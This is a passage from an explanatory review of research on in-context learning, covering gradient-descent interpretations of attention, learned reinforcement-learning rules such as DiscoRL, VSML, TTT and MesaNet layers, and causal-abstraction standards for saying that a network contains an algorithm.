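If a model condenses its examples into a representation of a single task, a prompt that switches tasks partway through should make its predictions worse. Rød and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions. The more linear examples came before the quadratic ones, the worse the network predicted the quadratic function, and additional quadratic examples helped less and less. The networks that had trained on both kinds of function in random order from the start recovered worst. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the results are only weak evidence about what happens in one.

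### Whether the examples act like fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that a language model implicitly fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt by gradient descent. They started from the same identity between linear attention and a gradient step that von Oswald and colleagues used for linear regression. They then compared GPT models given examples in the prompt with the same models fine-tuned on those examples, and found that prompting and fine-tuning changed the models' internal states in similar ways.

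Shen and colleagues (2023) objected, in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent only under conditions that real language models don't meet. GPT models use softmax attention, and nobody trained them specifically on regression problems. Rearranging the examples can also change a language model's predictions a lot, but it doesn't change a gradient step on the whole set, because that step is a sum over the examples.

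Deutch and colleagues (2023) re-examined the measurements in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found that untrained models, which can't learn in context, got similarity scores about as high as trained ones. The scores therefore don't show that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning. Mikulik and colleagues had the same problem when they compared the states of recurrent networks with those of Bayes-optimal agents.

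Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that information flows differently in fine-tuning and in-context learning. In fine-tuning, the error at the output is passed backward through the layers, so the change to an early layer depends on all the later ones. When a model processes a prompt, early layers finish before later layers start, so later layers can't affect them. A variant of gradient descent that respects this restriction matched in-context learning better, but people don't use that variant for fine-tuning.

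In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin and colleagues started from an identity that does hold for softmax attention. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Without the examples, attention passes the vector a to this layer, and with the examples it passes a + d. Then

W(a + d) = W′a, where W′ = W + (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because aᵀa = ‖a‖². So adding the examples has exactly the same effect on the layer's output as leaving them out and changing the weights from W to W′. The change is a matrix of rank one, like the change from a single gradient step on one example.

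For instance, let W be the row (1, 2), a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the examples, the output is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The formula gives W′ = (3, 2), and multiplying this by a also gives 3.

The identity is correct, but it holds for any weights and any context as long as a isn't zero, including an untrained network or a prompt full of irrelevant text. It therefore shows that the context acts like a change of weights, but not that the change is an improvement or follows the slope of a loss.

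The new weights also depend on the query. Suppose a different query gives a = (0, 1), with the same d. The output with the examples is 4, and the formula gives W′ = (1, 4). The weights from the first query, (3, 2), would give 2. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights that is used for all queries, but here each query needs its own. In Woerner and colleagues' terms, the identity describes a function g and doesn't supply a separate predictor.

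Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the context one token at a time produces a series of weight changes that can be written as gradient steps. But the loss changes with every token and is defined by the weight change it is meant to explain, and any series of weight changes can be written as gradient steps if the loss is defined that way.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves another equivalence of this type. For squared loss, fixed features and a linear output, changing a model's parameters explicitly to suit the context and adapting implicitly through the input both amount to a form of ridge regression. Such results are useful for comparing methods, but they concern what the two procedures compute under those conditions, so they can't show which steps a particular language model takes.

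### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

If learning from a prompt were the same as fine-tuning, a model should draw the same conclusions from a set of facts either way. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They wrote sets of made-up facts, many with nonsense words so that the model couldn't rely on its original training. They either fine-tuned a model on a set or put the whole set in its prompt, then asked it questions that required some inference.

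The clearest difference was in reversals. If one invented animal is more dangerous than another, then the second is less dangerous than the first. Models usually drew such conclusions when the facts were in the prompt. After fine-tuning on isolated facts in one direction, they often could not answer questions in the other direction, though they sometimes could when the facts were part of a larger body of knowledge.

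The prompt has an advantage here because the model can attend to the original sentence while it answers. After fine-tuning, the model has to retrieve the fact from its weights, which it was trained to do in only one direction. Whatever the reason, the two ways of learning have different inductive biases, even though the model and the facts are the same. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that prompts work by implicitly performing ordinary fine-tuning.

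Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to transfer this advantage to fine-tuning. They had the model draw conclusions from facts in its prompt, then added those conclusions to the fine-tuning data. This made the fine-tuned model generalise better. A learning procedure that nobody had designed was therefore producing some of the training data for gradient descent.

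## Systems in which part of the learning algorithm is written down

Designers can write some parts of a learning algorithm and leave the others to training. Fitting the line y = wx by gradient descent involves a loss, an update rule that turns the loss into a change in w, a starting value for w, and a representation, which is the form in which the learner receives its inputs. Using x² as the input instead of x, for example, changes the predictions. In MAML, people write the loss and the update rule, while meta-training supplies the starting weights and, through them, the network's initial features.

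Woerner and colleagues call whole systems "explicit" or "implicit". But some systems combine a written loss with a learned update rule, or a learned loss with a written update rule, so it is more informative to say whether each part was written or learned.

### Learned targets for a reinforcement learner

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, V ← V + α(r − V), is a gradient step on the loss ½(r − V)², in which the reward r is the target for the estimate V. If V is 0.5, r is 1 and α is 0.1, V rises to 0.55. Much of the design work in reinforcement learning goes into choosing better targets than the latest reward.

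*disco rl*, the web page for a *Nature* paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), describes DiscoRL, a system that learns these targets. A neural network, called the meta-network, takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the agent should reduce. In the toy example, if the meta-network returned a target of 0.8 instead of 1, the same gradient step would move V to 0.53.

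The agent is a separate network that plays, for example, a video game. It outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and several predictions, some of which have no meaning assigned in advance. The meta-network supplies targets for these outputs, and gradient descent changes the agent's weights to bring the outputs closer to the targets.

To find a good meta-network, Oh and colleagues started with a random one and used it to train a large population of agents, each in its own environment. They estimated how a small change to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance after learning, adjusted it to improve that performance, and repeated. They could then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents. In the bandit experiments, by contrast, the agent's weights were frozen and it learned only through its state.

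Meta-training therefore found the targets and also determined what the undefined predictions meant. Oh and colleagues analysed these predictions and found that some anticipated large rewards or how evenly the agent would later spread its probability over the actions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) had described an earlier system that already learned both what to predict and how to learn from those predictions.

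The designers fixed the agent's architecture, the information that reaches the meta-network, and the use of gradient descent on the agent's weights. The search therefore can't find a rule that works without gradient descent.

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) describes OPEN as a learned optimiser. In the experiments of *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), OPEN replaces only the part of PPO, a standard hand-designed method, that determines how far each weight moves.

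### How well the discovered rule transfers

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule's. This is the average of the middle half of the results, and Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. The score doesn't show that the rule generalises, because it comes from the same games used to discover the rule.

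Oh and colleagues applied Disco57 unchanged to ProcGen, a set of randomly generated games, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both sets to the discovery environments to produce a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), none of which they had used to discover either rule.

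They report that the rules perform well in unfamiliar environments, even with very different observations and actions, and in agents much larger than those used for discovery. Across their benchmarks, the rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods. Performance also improved as the discovery environments grew in number and variety, much as training on more tasks helped transformers learn new ones.

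*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* describes Disco103 as matching or beating human-designed rules on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter. Of these, only Crafter was not used to discover the rule. The paper notes that the rule was discovered in single-agent environments, and tests it alongside a teammate that is learning at the same time.

Finding such a rule takes a lot of training. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a small-scale project that follows the same procedure, Disco57 reached its best reported form after about 600 million steps in each game, or roughly 34 billion in total.

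### One small rule on every connection

In *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) wrote down the loss but learned the update rule. Their system, VSML, did slightly better than GPICL on the tests with scrambled digits.

In an ordinary one-layer network, the connection from an input to an output has a single weight w. Gradient descent changes it by

w ← w − αxe

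where x is the value at the input and e is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The rule needs only information from the two ends of the connection, and it is the same for every connection.

VSML keeps this layout but replaces the formula with a tiny LSTM. Each connection stores a short list of numbers instead of one weight. The LSTM updates the list using its current contents, a signal from the connection's input end and a signal carrying e from its output end. It also determines what the connection passes on, so meta-training has to produce a way to make predictions as well as a way to learn from errors. The designers' loss still supplies e, but nothing computes a gradient for the stored numbers.

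Every connection uses the same LSTM weights. A larger network has more connections and stores more numbers, but the rule stays the same size. In the main experiments, about 2,400 shared weights controlled about 257,200 stored numbers. An ordinary LSTM has more weights than stored numbers. The 48-unit network that Wang and colleagues used for bandits has 9,216 weights between its units alone, but its state holds only 96 numbers. Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that such a network has plenty of room to store solutions to its training tasks but little memory for learning new ones.

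The researchers first trained the small LSTM to copy backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a network with several layers. Running the trained system forward then produced learning, reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST digits for a network without a hidden layer and 87% with one. On Fashion-MNIST, which was not used for the copying, accuracy was 80% and 76%. Ordinary gradient descent reduced the loss further, perhaps because small copying errors accumulated. In this experiment people specified the algorithm, but the system carried it out using trained weights.

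Kirsch and Schmidhuber then meta-trained VSML from scratch on MNIST, without showing it backpropagation. The resulting rule learned from a stream of digits much faster than gradient descent with one update per example. It also learned to classify clothing, while an ordinary LSTM trained the same way overfitted to the digits. When the researchers varied the number of classes and the image size during meta-training, the rule worked about equally well on six configurations that meta-training had not included.

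To see how VSML learned, the researchers showed it each digit twice in a row. After a wrong answer, it almost always answered correctly the second time, with high confidence. Gradient descent made many mistakes and failed to adapt within the 20 examples, even when they tried several learning rates and repeated steps on the same image. Although the architecture can imitate backpropagation, meta-training led to a different rule that quickly associates an image with its label.

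After this fast start, VSML sometimes stopped improving too early, and it did not match gradient descent that used large amounts of data in batches. It also needs more computation, because the number of operations per connection grows with the square of the number of values stored there. Even with 16 values, each connection needs a few hundred operations, compared with a handful in an ordinary network.

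DiscoRL and VSML each learn a part of the learning algorithm that the other's designers specified, a difference that Kirsch's scale of built-in structure can't show.

### Layers that train a small model as they read

In the regression experiments, researchers looked for gradient descent in trained attention layers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) instead built gradient descent into the layer in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*. Their test-time-training (TTT) layers are recurrent, and their state is the weights W of a small model. As the network reads text, it updates W by taking gradient steps on that text.

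The layer multiplies each token x by three matrices to get a key k, a value v and a query q, the same three quantities that an attention layer uses. In the simplest version, the small model is linear and its task is to predict the value from the key. The inner loss is ‖Wk − v‖², and with step size η the update is

W ← W − 2η(Wk − v)kᵀ

The layer then outputs Wq. Suppose that all these quantities are single numbers, that η is ½ and that W starts at 0. The first token has key 1 and value 2, which moves W to 2. The second token has key 2 and value 4. W already predicts this value correctly, so W stays at 2. The third token has key 1 and value 3. The prediction is 2, so the error is −1 and W moves to 3. If the third token's query is 3, the output is 9.

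If every gradient were computed at W = 0 instead, the updates would add up to 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 13, and the output would be 39. This version is identical to linear attention, as in the regression experiments. In practice, Sun and colleagues compromise by computing the gradients for 16 tokens at a time from the same W, which is faster than updating after every token.

The squared error and the gradient step are written down. The outer training, which is ordinary next-token prediction, sets the three matrices, the starting W and a step size that varies from token to token. The matrices control which features of a token serve as input and which as label, so the outer training determines the learning problem.

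The learned starting point matters much less than it does in MAML. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In a small model, learning the starting W raised perplexity slightly, from 15.23 to 15.27, though after later additions training was unstable unless the starting W was learned. Taking a step every 16 tokens, instead of computing all 2,048 gradients at the starting W, lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest improvement from any single change.

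Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, went further and built a layer that solves its inner problem almost exactly at every token. Its loss covers all the tokens so far, although the network can learn to let old ones fade, and includes a penalty on large weights. With single numbers, a penalty of ½ΛW² and no fading, the solution is

W = Σvk / (Σk² + Λ)

For the same three tokens and Λ = 0.5, this gives 13/6.5 = 2 and an output of 6. This layer balances all three tokens, whereas the TTT layer fitted the third perfectly and no longer fitted the first two. It keeps only the two running sums and finds the solution with conjugate gradient, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations.

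### Cost and performance compared with attention

An ordinary attention layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so at token 32,000 it does 16 times as many comparisons as at token 2,000. A TTT or MesaNet layer has a state of fixed size, so each token requires the same amount of computation however long the text is, apart from variation in the number of steps the MesaNet solver takes.

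Sun and colleagues compared models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 2,000 tokens of context and equal computation, the linear TTT model performed about as well as a transformer and Mamba, a modern recurrent network. With 8,000 tokens, it outperformed Mamba. The transformer had good perplexity for its size but needed too much computation to be competitive. On books, the transformer and the TTT models kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba stopped improving after 16,000.

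A training step at the shorter length took 0.27 seconds for linear TTT and 0.30 seconds for the transformer. A version of TTT whose small model was a two-layer network used long contexts better, but it ran much more slowly than expected from its operation count.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The models differed only in the layer that combines information across positions. The table gives their average accuracies in per cent. Gated DeltaNet takes one gradient step per token and lets old information fade.

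| Model | Reasoning that needs long context | Recalling facts from the prompt | Unscrambling words from 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.84 | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 45.03 | 41.79 | 10.10 |
| Transformer | 45.54 | 52.27 | 6.98 |

MesaNet matched the transformer's average perplexity, but it predicted better early in a text and worse later. It scored more than ten points lower on recall, probably because its state compresses what attention stores in full. Solving the inner problem accurately helped on recall and unscrambling, but made little difference on reasoning.

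The extra accuracy requires more computation. A layer that runs 30 solver steps needs roughly 30 times as many operations as linear attention. Stopping as soon as the solution was accurate enough cut the average to about nine steps without making predictions worse. Von Oswald and colleagues still consider the added computation the biggest shortcoming.

### Written layers inside a learned procedure

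MesaNet's inner objective and the method that minimises it are written in its code. Von Oswald and colleagues connect this to mesa-optimisation, but note that training discovers only the objectives, not the optimisers. The full network contains many such layers with ordinary ones in between, and training determines what each layer solves and how the next one uses the answer. In nearly every layer, only one or two heads have problems that get harder to solve as the text grows. Nobody wrote the procedure by which the whole network learns to unscramble words from 100 examples.

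Sun and colleagues show that softmax attention in an ordinary transformer is exactly the Nadaraya–Watson estimator (a textbook form of soft nearest neighbours) with a learned measure of similarity. A single attention layer can therefore look like an explicit learner with a learned representation, even when the network's overall procedure is implicit.

In the table, "training" means the outer training, and "update rule" means how the learner's stored numbers change.

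| System | Loss | Update rule | Starting point | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL | Training, through the targets | Designers (gradient descent) | Designers (a new agent) | Designers choose the agent's architecture, and each agent learns its own features |
| VSML | Designers, through the error at the outputs | Training | Designers (random states) | Designers lay out the connections, and training determines what their stored numbers mean |
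| TTT layer | Designers choose squared error, and training chooses the inputs and labels | Designers choose gradient descent, and training sets the step size | Training | Training, within a model form that designers choose |
| MesaNet layer | Designers choose penalised squared error, and training chooses the inputs, labels and rate of fading | Designers (conjugate gradient) | Makes no difference to the exact solution | Training, for a linear model that designers choose |

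## What it takes for a network to contain an algorithm

A MesaNet layer contains conjugate gradient because its designers wrote that method into its code. It is less clear what it would mean for a trained transformer to contain gradient descent or Newton's method, since nobody programmed either one into it. Researchers have judged such claims by a network's predictions, its internal states, and what it learns fastest when training resumes. A network can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

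### Two algorithms for one function

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives a simple example of two algorithms that compute the same function. A network could compute 2x + 2 by doubling the input and then adding 2, or by adding 1 and then doubling, which is 2(x + 1). For the input 3, the first algorithm produces 6 as its intermediate value and the second produces 4, but both output 8. Their outputs match for every input, so no test based only on inputs and outputs can show which algorithm the network uses.

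Learning algorithms have the same problem. The formula for one gradient step from zero also describes a sum of the support labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. The first procedure fits a line and the second compares the query with stored examples, but they return the same prediction for every support set and query.

### Judging by behaviour

By the behavioural standard, any map from data to predictions counts as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve with more data. Woerner and colleagues similarly define an implicit algorithm only by how the network behaves on different support sets. The bandit-playing LSTMs, the regression transformers, TAIL and TabPFN all meet this standard on the kinds of task where researchers have seen them improve with more data. A network that has memorised its training tasks also meets it, but only on those tasks.

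This standard is the easiest to test, but it can't identify a method. If a transformer's predictions match least squares, they are equally consistent with solving the equations directly and with taking a thousand gradient steps. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, object that under this standard an algorithm is only a compressed description of the network's inputs and outputs. They add that extra measurements, such as reaction times, can rule out some candidates. Reaction times are little help with a standard transformer, because it does the same amount of computation for every query with the same number of examples.

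### Looking for the algorithm's parts

On the parts standard, the network must have internal states that correspond to the algorithm's steps and have the same effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this precise with a theory called causal abstraction. Its main example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second pair matches, and the answer is yes if they are equal.

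Suppose a network is given two circles, then a star and a square. In the algorithm, B₁ is yes, B₂ is no, and the answer is no. To test whether the network works this way, researchers run it on another input whose second pair matches. They take the internal state they think stands for B₂ and copy it into the original run. In the algorithm, changing B₂ to yes changes the answer to yes, so the network's answer should change too. If the network and the algorithm give the same answer after every such replacement, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

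Geiger and colleagues describe a small network with hand-chosen weights in which B₁ corresponds to two units that have equal values only if the first two inputs are equal. In trained networks, variables rarely correspond to units so neatly. In an earlier experiment with a network trained on this puzzle, Geiger and others found no group of units that corresponded to either variable, but they did find the variables after rotating the coordinates of a layer. For instance, if a network stores a variable as the sum of two units, neither unit alone reveals it, but a rotated axis running diagonally between them does.

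A probe shows only whether a state carries some information. Geiger and colleagues say that a state represents something only if the network also uses the information and the state can misrepresent it. The probes that recovered least-squares weights from a regression transformer therefore met only part of the requirement. The comparison of a transformer's layers with the steps of Newton's method also met only part of it, because it didn't replace any state. Among the trained networks, the transformer that memorised Markov chains has the best case for meeting the parts standard, because when Gibson and colleagues moved a task vector from one sequence to another, the network's predictions changed to match the transplanted vector.

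Errors can also make it unclear which algorithm a network contains. Garg's transformer matched least squares on ordinary inputs but not on inputs three times as large. It could be running least squares with mistakes, or running some messier algorithm perfectly. A strict reading of causal abstraction favours the messier algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler one may still be the better explanation, partly because simple algorithms may be more useful for prediction.

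Whether a network contains an algorithm can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. A linear attention layer computes α Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), and software can do the multiplications in either order. If it adds up the products yᵢxᵢ first, it stores a w that corresponds to the fitted line and that a researcher can replace. Multiplying each xᵢ by the query first gives the same predictions with the same weights, but never produces w.

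### When every algorithm fits every network

The parts standard depends on how freely researchers may match states of the network with states of the algorithm. Early philosophical accounts said that a physical system runs a program if some mapping turns the system's successive states into the program's. Geiger and colleagues credit Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) with the objection that this makes it trivial to claim that a system runs a program. For example, if a program goes through the states A, B, A while a rock warms in the sun, we can label the rock's first temperature A, its second B and its third A, and the rock then counts as running the program.

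David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program's state usually has several components. For a physical system to run the program, each component must correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails because the labels describe only what happened to it. They don't identify a part that someone could change to put the rock in the state the program would have reached after the same change. Causal abstraction builds on the same idea.

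In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the reply fails if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly weak conditions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task that could fit inside it, some mapping makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The main conditions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.

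These conditions suggest how such a mapping can exist. Because a layer's state identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the whole input and compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. After a replacement, the mapping can supply a state that produces the algorithm's answer. The mapping then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to produce the right outputs. With no limit on the mapping, the parts standard therefore tests only behaviour. If the result carries over to regression, a transformer that matches least squares contains, by that standard, direct solution, Newton's method and long-run gradient descent all at once.

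In practice, researchers have to learn the mapping from data, so Sutter and colleagues also tested learned mappings on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model must name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, replacing this variable had the predicted effect in 100% of test cases, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

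Two other results from Sutter and colleagues suggest ways to limit the problem. With a linear mapping, the fit for the largest model improved as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The nonlinear mapping failed when they fitted it on one set of names and tested it on different names.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence. They would say that a network implements an algorithm even under a very complicated mapping, because an experimenter can still use the mapping to control the network's outputs. But they don't think every such claim explains much. A good explanation should help predict what happens on new inputs or after further learning. If a child solves the picture puzzle by comparing B₁ and B₂, she should also manage pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A mapping that someone has to refit for arrows gives no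 reason to expect this.

Restricting the mappings to linear ones is sensible, but linear mappings can miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. Linear mappings can also find structure that isn't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a thought experiment in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a model of English that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject, whether the subject is a man or a woman. They then add a neuron whose value is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. It has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

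Suppose that the reading along another direction in the same layer is −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones, and that the model writes "are" when this number reading is positive. The sum of the gender and number readings is a new variable, equal to −1.5 for one man and 0.5 for one woman. To copy the woman's value into the man's sentence, the mapping adds 2, split equally between the two readings. This raises the number reading from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model writes "are". The experiment makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb, although in this example the choice depends only on the number reading.

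The researchers report that a standard search method also finds such false variables in trained models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. This finding calls for caution about experiments that search for the directions that best control a network. It matters less for Gibson and colleagues' experiment, because they changed a quantity that the circuit itself computes.

### What a network learns fastest

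Causal abstraction can't distinguish Morrison's two algorithms, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1), even without complicated mappings. Suppose a unit in the middle of a network holds the value h = 2x. A researcher can read h as 2x, or read h/2 + 1 as x + 1. Copying the unit's value from a run on the input 3 into a run on the input 10 produces the output 8, as both algorithms predict. Their predictions differ only if someone changes the numbers inside the algorithms. For example, replacing the multiplier 2 with 4 turns 2x + 2 into 4x + 2 and 2(x + 1) into 4x + 4.

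Under the transfer standard, researchers test for this difference by retraining the network. A network that uses 2x + 2 needs one change to compute 4x + 2 and two to compute 4x + 4, so it should learn 4x + 2 faster. A network that uses 2(x + 1) needs one change to compute 4(x + 1), which is 4x + 4, and two to compute 4(x + ½), which is 4x + 2, so it should learn 4x + 4 faster.

Morrison and colleagues trained 100 small networks on 2x + 2, with inputs between −50 and 50. The networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights. They then retrained each network on six pairs of new functions, from 4x + 2 and 4x + 4 up to 20x + 2 and 20x + 20. They classified a network as using the algorithm 2x + 2 if it learned the first function faster in at least five of the six pairs, and as using 2(x + 1) if it learned the second faster in at least five. By this rule, 13 networks used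 2x + 2, 54 used 2(x + 1), and 33 remained unclassified.

If a coin toss decided which function in each pair was learned faster, the rule would classify about 22 networks out of 100, far fewer than the 67 it did classify. But the pairs aren't independent tests, because a network that learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4 will probably also learn 8x + 2 faster than 8x + 8, whatever the reason. The result is good evidence that the networks have stable differences in what they learn easily, but calling those differences algorithms requires further argument.

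Other methods largely missed these differences:

- **Performance.** The networks' accuracy didn't predict their class, either on the original inputs or on inputs as large as 600.
- **Decoding.** Linear probes recovered both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every hidden layer of the networks. They were bound to do well, since both quantities are linear functions of the input.
- **Similarity of activity.** Networks in the same class had no more similar activity than networks in different classes.
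- **Similarity of weights.** Weights were slightly more alike within a class, but too slightly to predict a network's class reliably.

Morrison and colleagues found similar divisions in two image classification experiments that tested whether a network detects two shapes with the same label jointly or separately. They classified 53 of 60 networks on flat shapes and 56 of 60 on three-dimensional ones.

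Their most revealing case is a network they built by hand, which multiplies the input by one weight of 2 and adds a constant through another weight of 2. Judged by its parts, it computes 2x + 2. When they retrained it with ordinary gradient descent, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, which is consistent with that reading. They then added a penalty for any difference between the two weights, which favours moving both from 2 to 4 together, and the same network learned 4x + 4 faster. By the transfer standard, the network contains 2x + 2 under ordinary gradient descent and 2(x + 1) when the penalty is added.

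Morrison and colleagues leave open whether this is an error of the method or a discovery about what algorithms are. Morrison had already proposed using learning speed to define what it is to implement an algorithm, and he accepts that a network's algorithm then depends on its learning rule and training data. This is hard to accept for networks that learn in context. Their weights stay frozen while they learn, but their algorithm would depend on how somebody might change those weights later. On this definition, two identical copies of TabPFN would contain different algorithms if their owners planned to fine-tune them differently.

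Transfer could still provide evidence. A regression transformer that stores its ridge penalty as a single adjustable quantity should need little retraining to handle a new noise level. If it needs as much retraining as a network starting from scratch, the result would count against the description. None of the regression experiments described earlier included this test. The test also can't help with a network that is unable to learn, and Morrison and colleagues warn that the largest language models might need too much fine-tuning data.

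For trained networks with frozen weights, the parts standard remains the most informative, as long as researchers restrict the mapping in advance and test it on inputs they didn't use to fit it. Claims that meet only the behavioural standard are worth making, but they are more accurate when worded as "behaves like ridge regression" than as "contains ridge regression".

### Three meanings of "nobody specified"

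People who say that nobody specified a network's learning algorithm may mean that nobody wrote the procedure, that nobody chose the behaviour, or that nobody expected it. Woerner and colleagues' definition requires only that nobody wrote the procedure, and the other two claims are often false for the systems it covers.

TabPFN's designers chose its behaviour when they wrote the program that generates its training tables, but they didn't write its procedure. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, some transformers approximated ridge regression although the objective favoured memorisation, so the designers neither wrote the procedure nor chose the behaviour through the objective. With language models, the people who wrote the training text created learning tasks without knowing it.

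Whether anyone expected a behaviour depends on who was paying attention and what they knew. The bandit networks' behaviour surprised some readers, though Rohin Shah objected that anyone who had worked out the best policy would have predicted it. Kirsch and colleagues were trying to produce networks that learn new tasks, but near the threshold even they couldn't have known whether a given run would learn or memorise.

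The version of VSML that Kirsch and Schmidhuber trained to copy backpropagation is hard to classify under the definition. Somebody specified the algorithm, which would make it explicit, but training produced the version that runs, which would make it implicit.

### Identical weights with different histories

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer of linear attention that nearly matched one whose weights they had set by hand. If the match were exact, the two layers would have the same weights, go through the same internal states and return the same predictions. But the hand-built layer would be algorithm-explicit, because its designers wrote down a gradient step and chose weights to carry it out, while the trained layer would be algorithm-implicit, because nobody specified its procedure. The distinction must therefore concern where a procedure came from, since the layers themselves would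 be identical.

This argument is stronger than one that compares a network with a short program that has the same outputs, because a defender could say that those two work differently inside. It also doesn't depend on a single layer. *Task Agnostic Architecture for Algorithm Induction via Implicit Composition* (Sindhi and Budvytis, 2024) describes RASP and Tracr, tools that researchers have used to work out how transformer weights can represent programs for sorting a list or checking brackets. Whether training would find such weights is a separate question. Someone given only a file of weights might be unable to tell whether a person or a training run had produced it.

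A network also remains implicit after people learn what procedure it uses. Sindhi and Budvytis recount how Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on modular addition, the kind of addition used for hours on a clock, and found that it combined Fourier transforms with trigonometric identities. The procedure is now published, but the network is still implicit by the definition, because nobody specified the procedure for it.

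The best reply is that a procedure's origin determines what people can know about it in advance. Someone who sets a linear layer's weights by hand to take a gradient step knows before running it what it will do with inputs three times as large as usual. Garg and colleagues had to test their trained transformer to learn that it does badly on such inputs. Origin also affects whether repeating the process gives the same result. Setting the weights by hand again gives the same procedure, but in Gibson and colleagues' experiment with 94 Markov chains, training runs that differed only in their random seed produced different circuits.

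The reply works as a rule of thumb, but it has exceptions in both directions. MAML's gradient step is fully specified, but the specification may reveal little about its behaviour, because with suitable starting weights the step can approximate any learning rule that ignores the order of the examples. A trained procedure may also be predictable. Ahn and colleagues proved what the best single layer of linear attention computes, so someone who knew the theorem, and knew that training would reach the optimum, could describe the layer before training it. In both cases, predicting the system's behaviour requires an argument that connects it to the design, and writing the procedure down usually makes such an argument easier to find.

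## What the distinction explains about generalisation

Woerner and colleagues say their distinction not only records where a procedure came from but also explains why some systems generalise more broadly than others. A system can generalise to a new input or to a new task. It generalises to a new input if it sees three labelled photographs each of two mushroom species and then names the species in a new photograph. It generalises to a new task if it has practised only on mushrooms and then uses three photographs each of two beetle species to learn to tell them apart.

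Assumptions written into a learning algorithm are supposed to help it generalise to new tasks when training tasks are scarce, and to hurt when the test tasks are very different. Implicit learners take their assumptions from the training tasks, so they need more of these tasks. But "new task" is ambiguous. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) separates learning a truly new task from recovering one that appeared in training, and new tasks also vary in how similar they are to the training tasks.

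### Why every learner needs assumptions

Suppose there are only three inputs, A, B and C, and each has the label 0 or 1. There are eight ways to label them, and each is a possible task. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. If A and B both have the label 1, two of the eight tasks fit, one with C = 1 and one with C = 0. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right on one and wrong on the other. The same is true for the other three combinations of labels for A and B, so every learner averages 50% on C over the eight tasks, even one that always predicts the opposite of A's label.

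This is a small case of the no-free-lunch result. If every labelling of the inputs is equally likely, no learning algorithm does better than any other on inputs outside the support set.

A learner can beat chance only if some tasks are more common than others. If inputs A, B and C always have the same label, copying A's label to predict C's is always right. A programmer who knows this can write the copying rule, and meta-training can find it from a sample of tasks. But if the tasks change so that C's label always differs from A's, both the written rule and the trained network that copies A will be wrong every time. An implicit learner therefore also relies on assumptions, which can fail in the same way as written ones.

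### How many training tasks it takes

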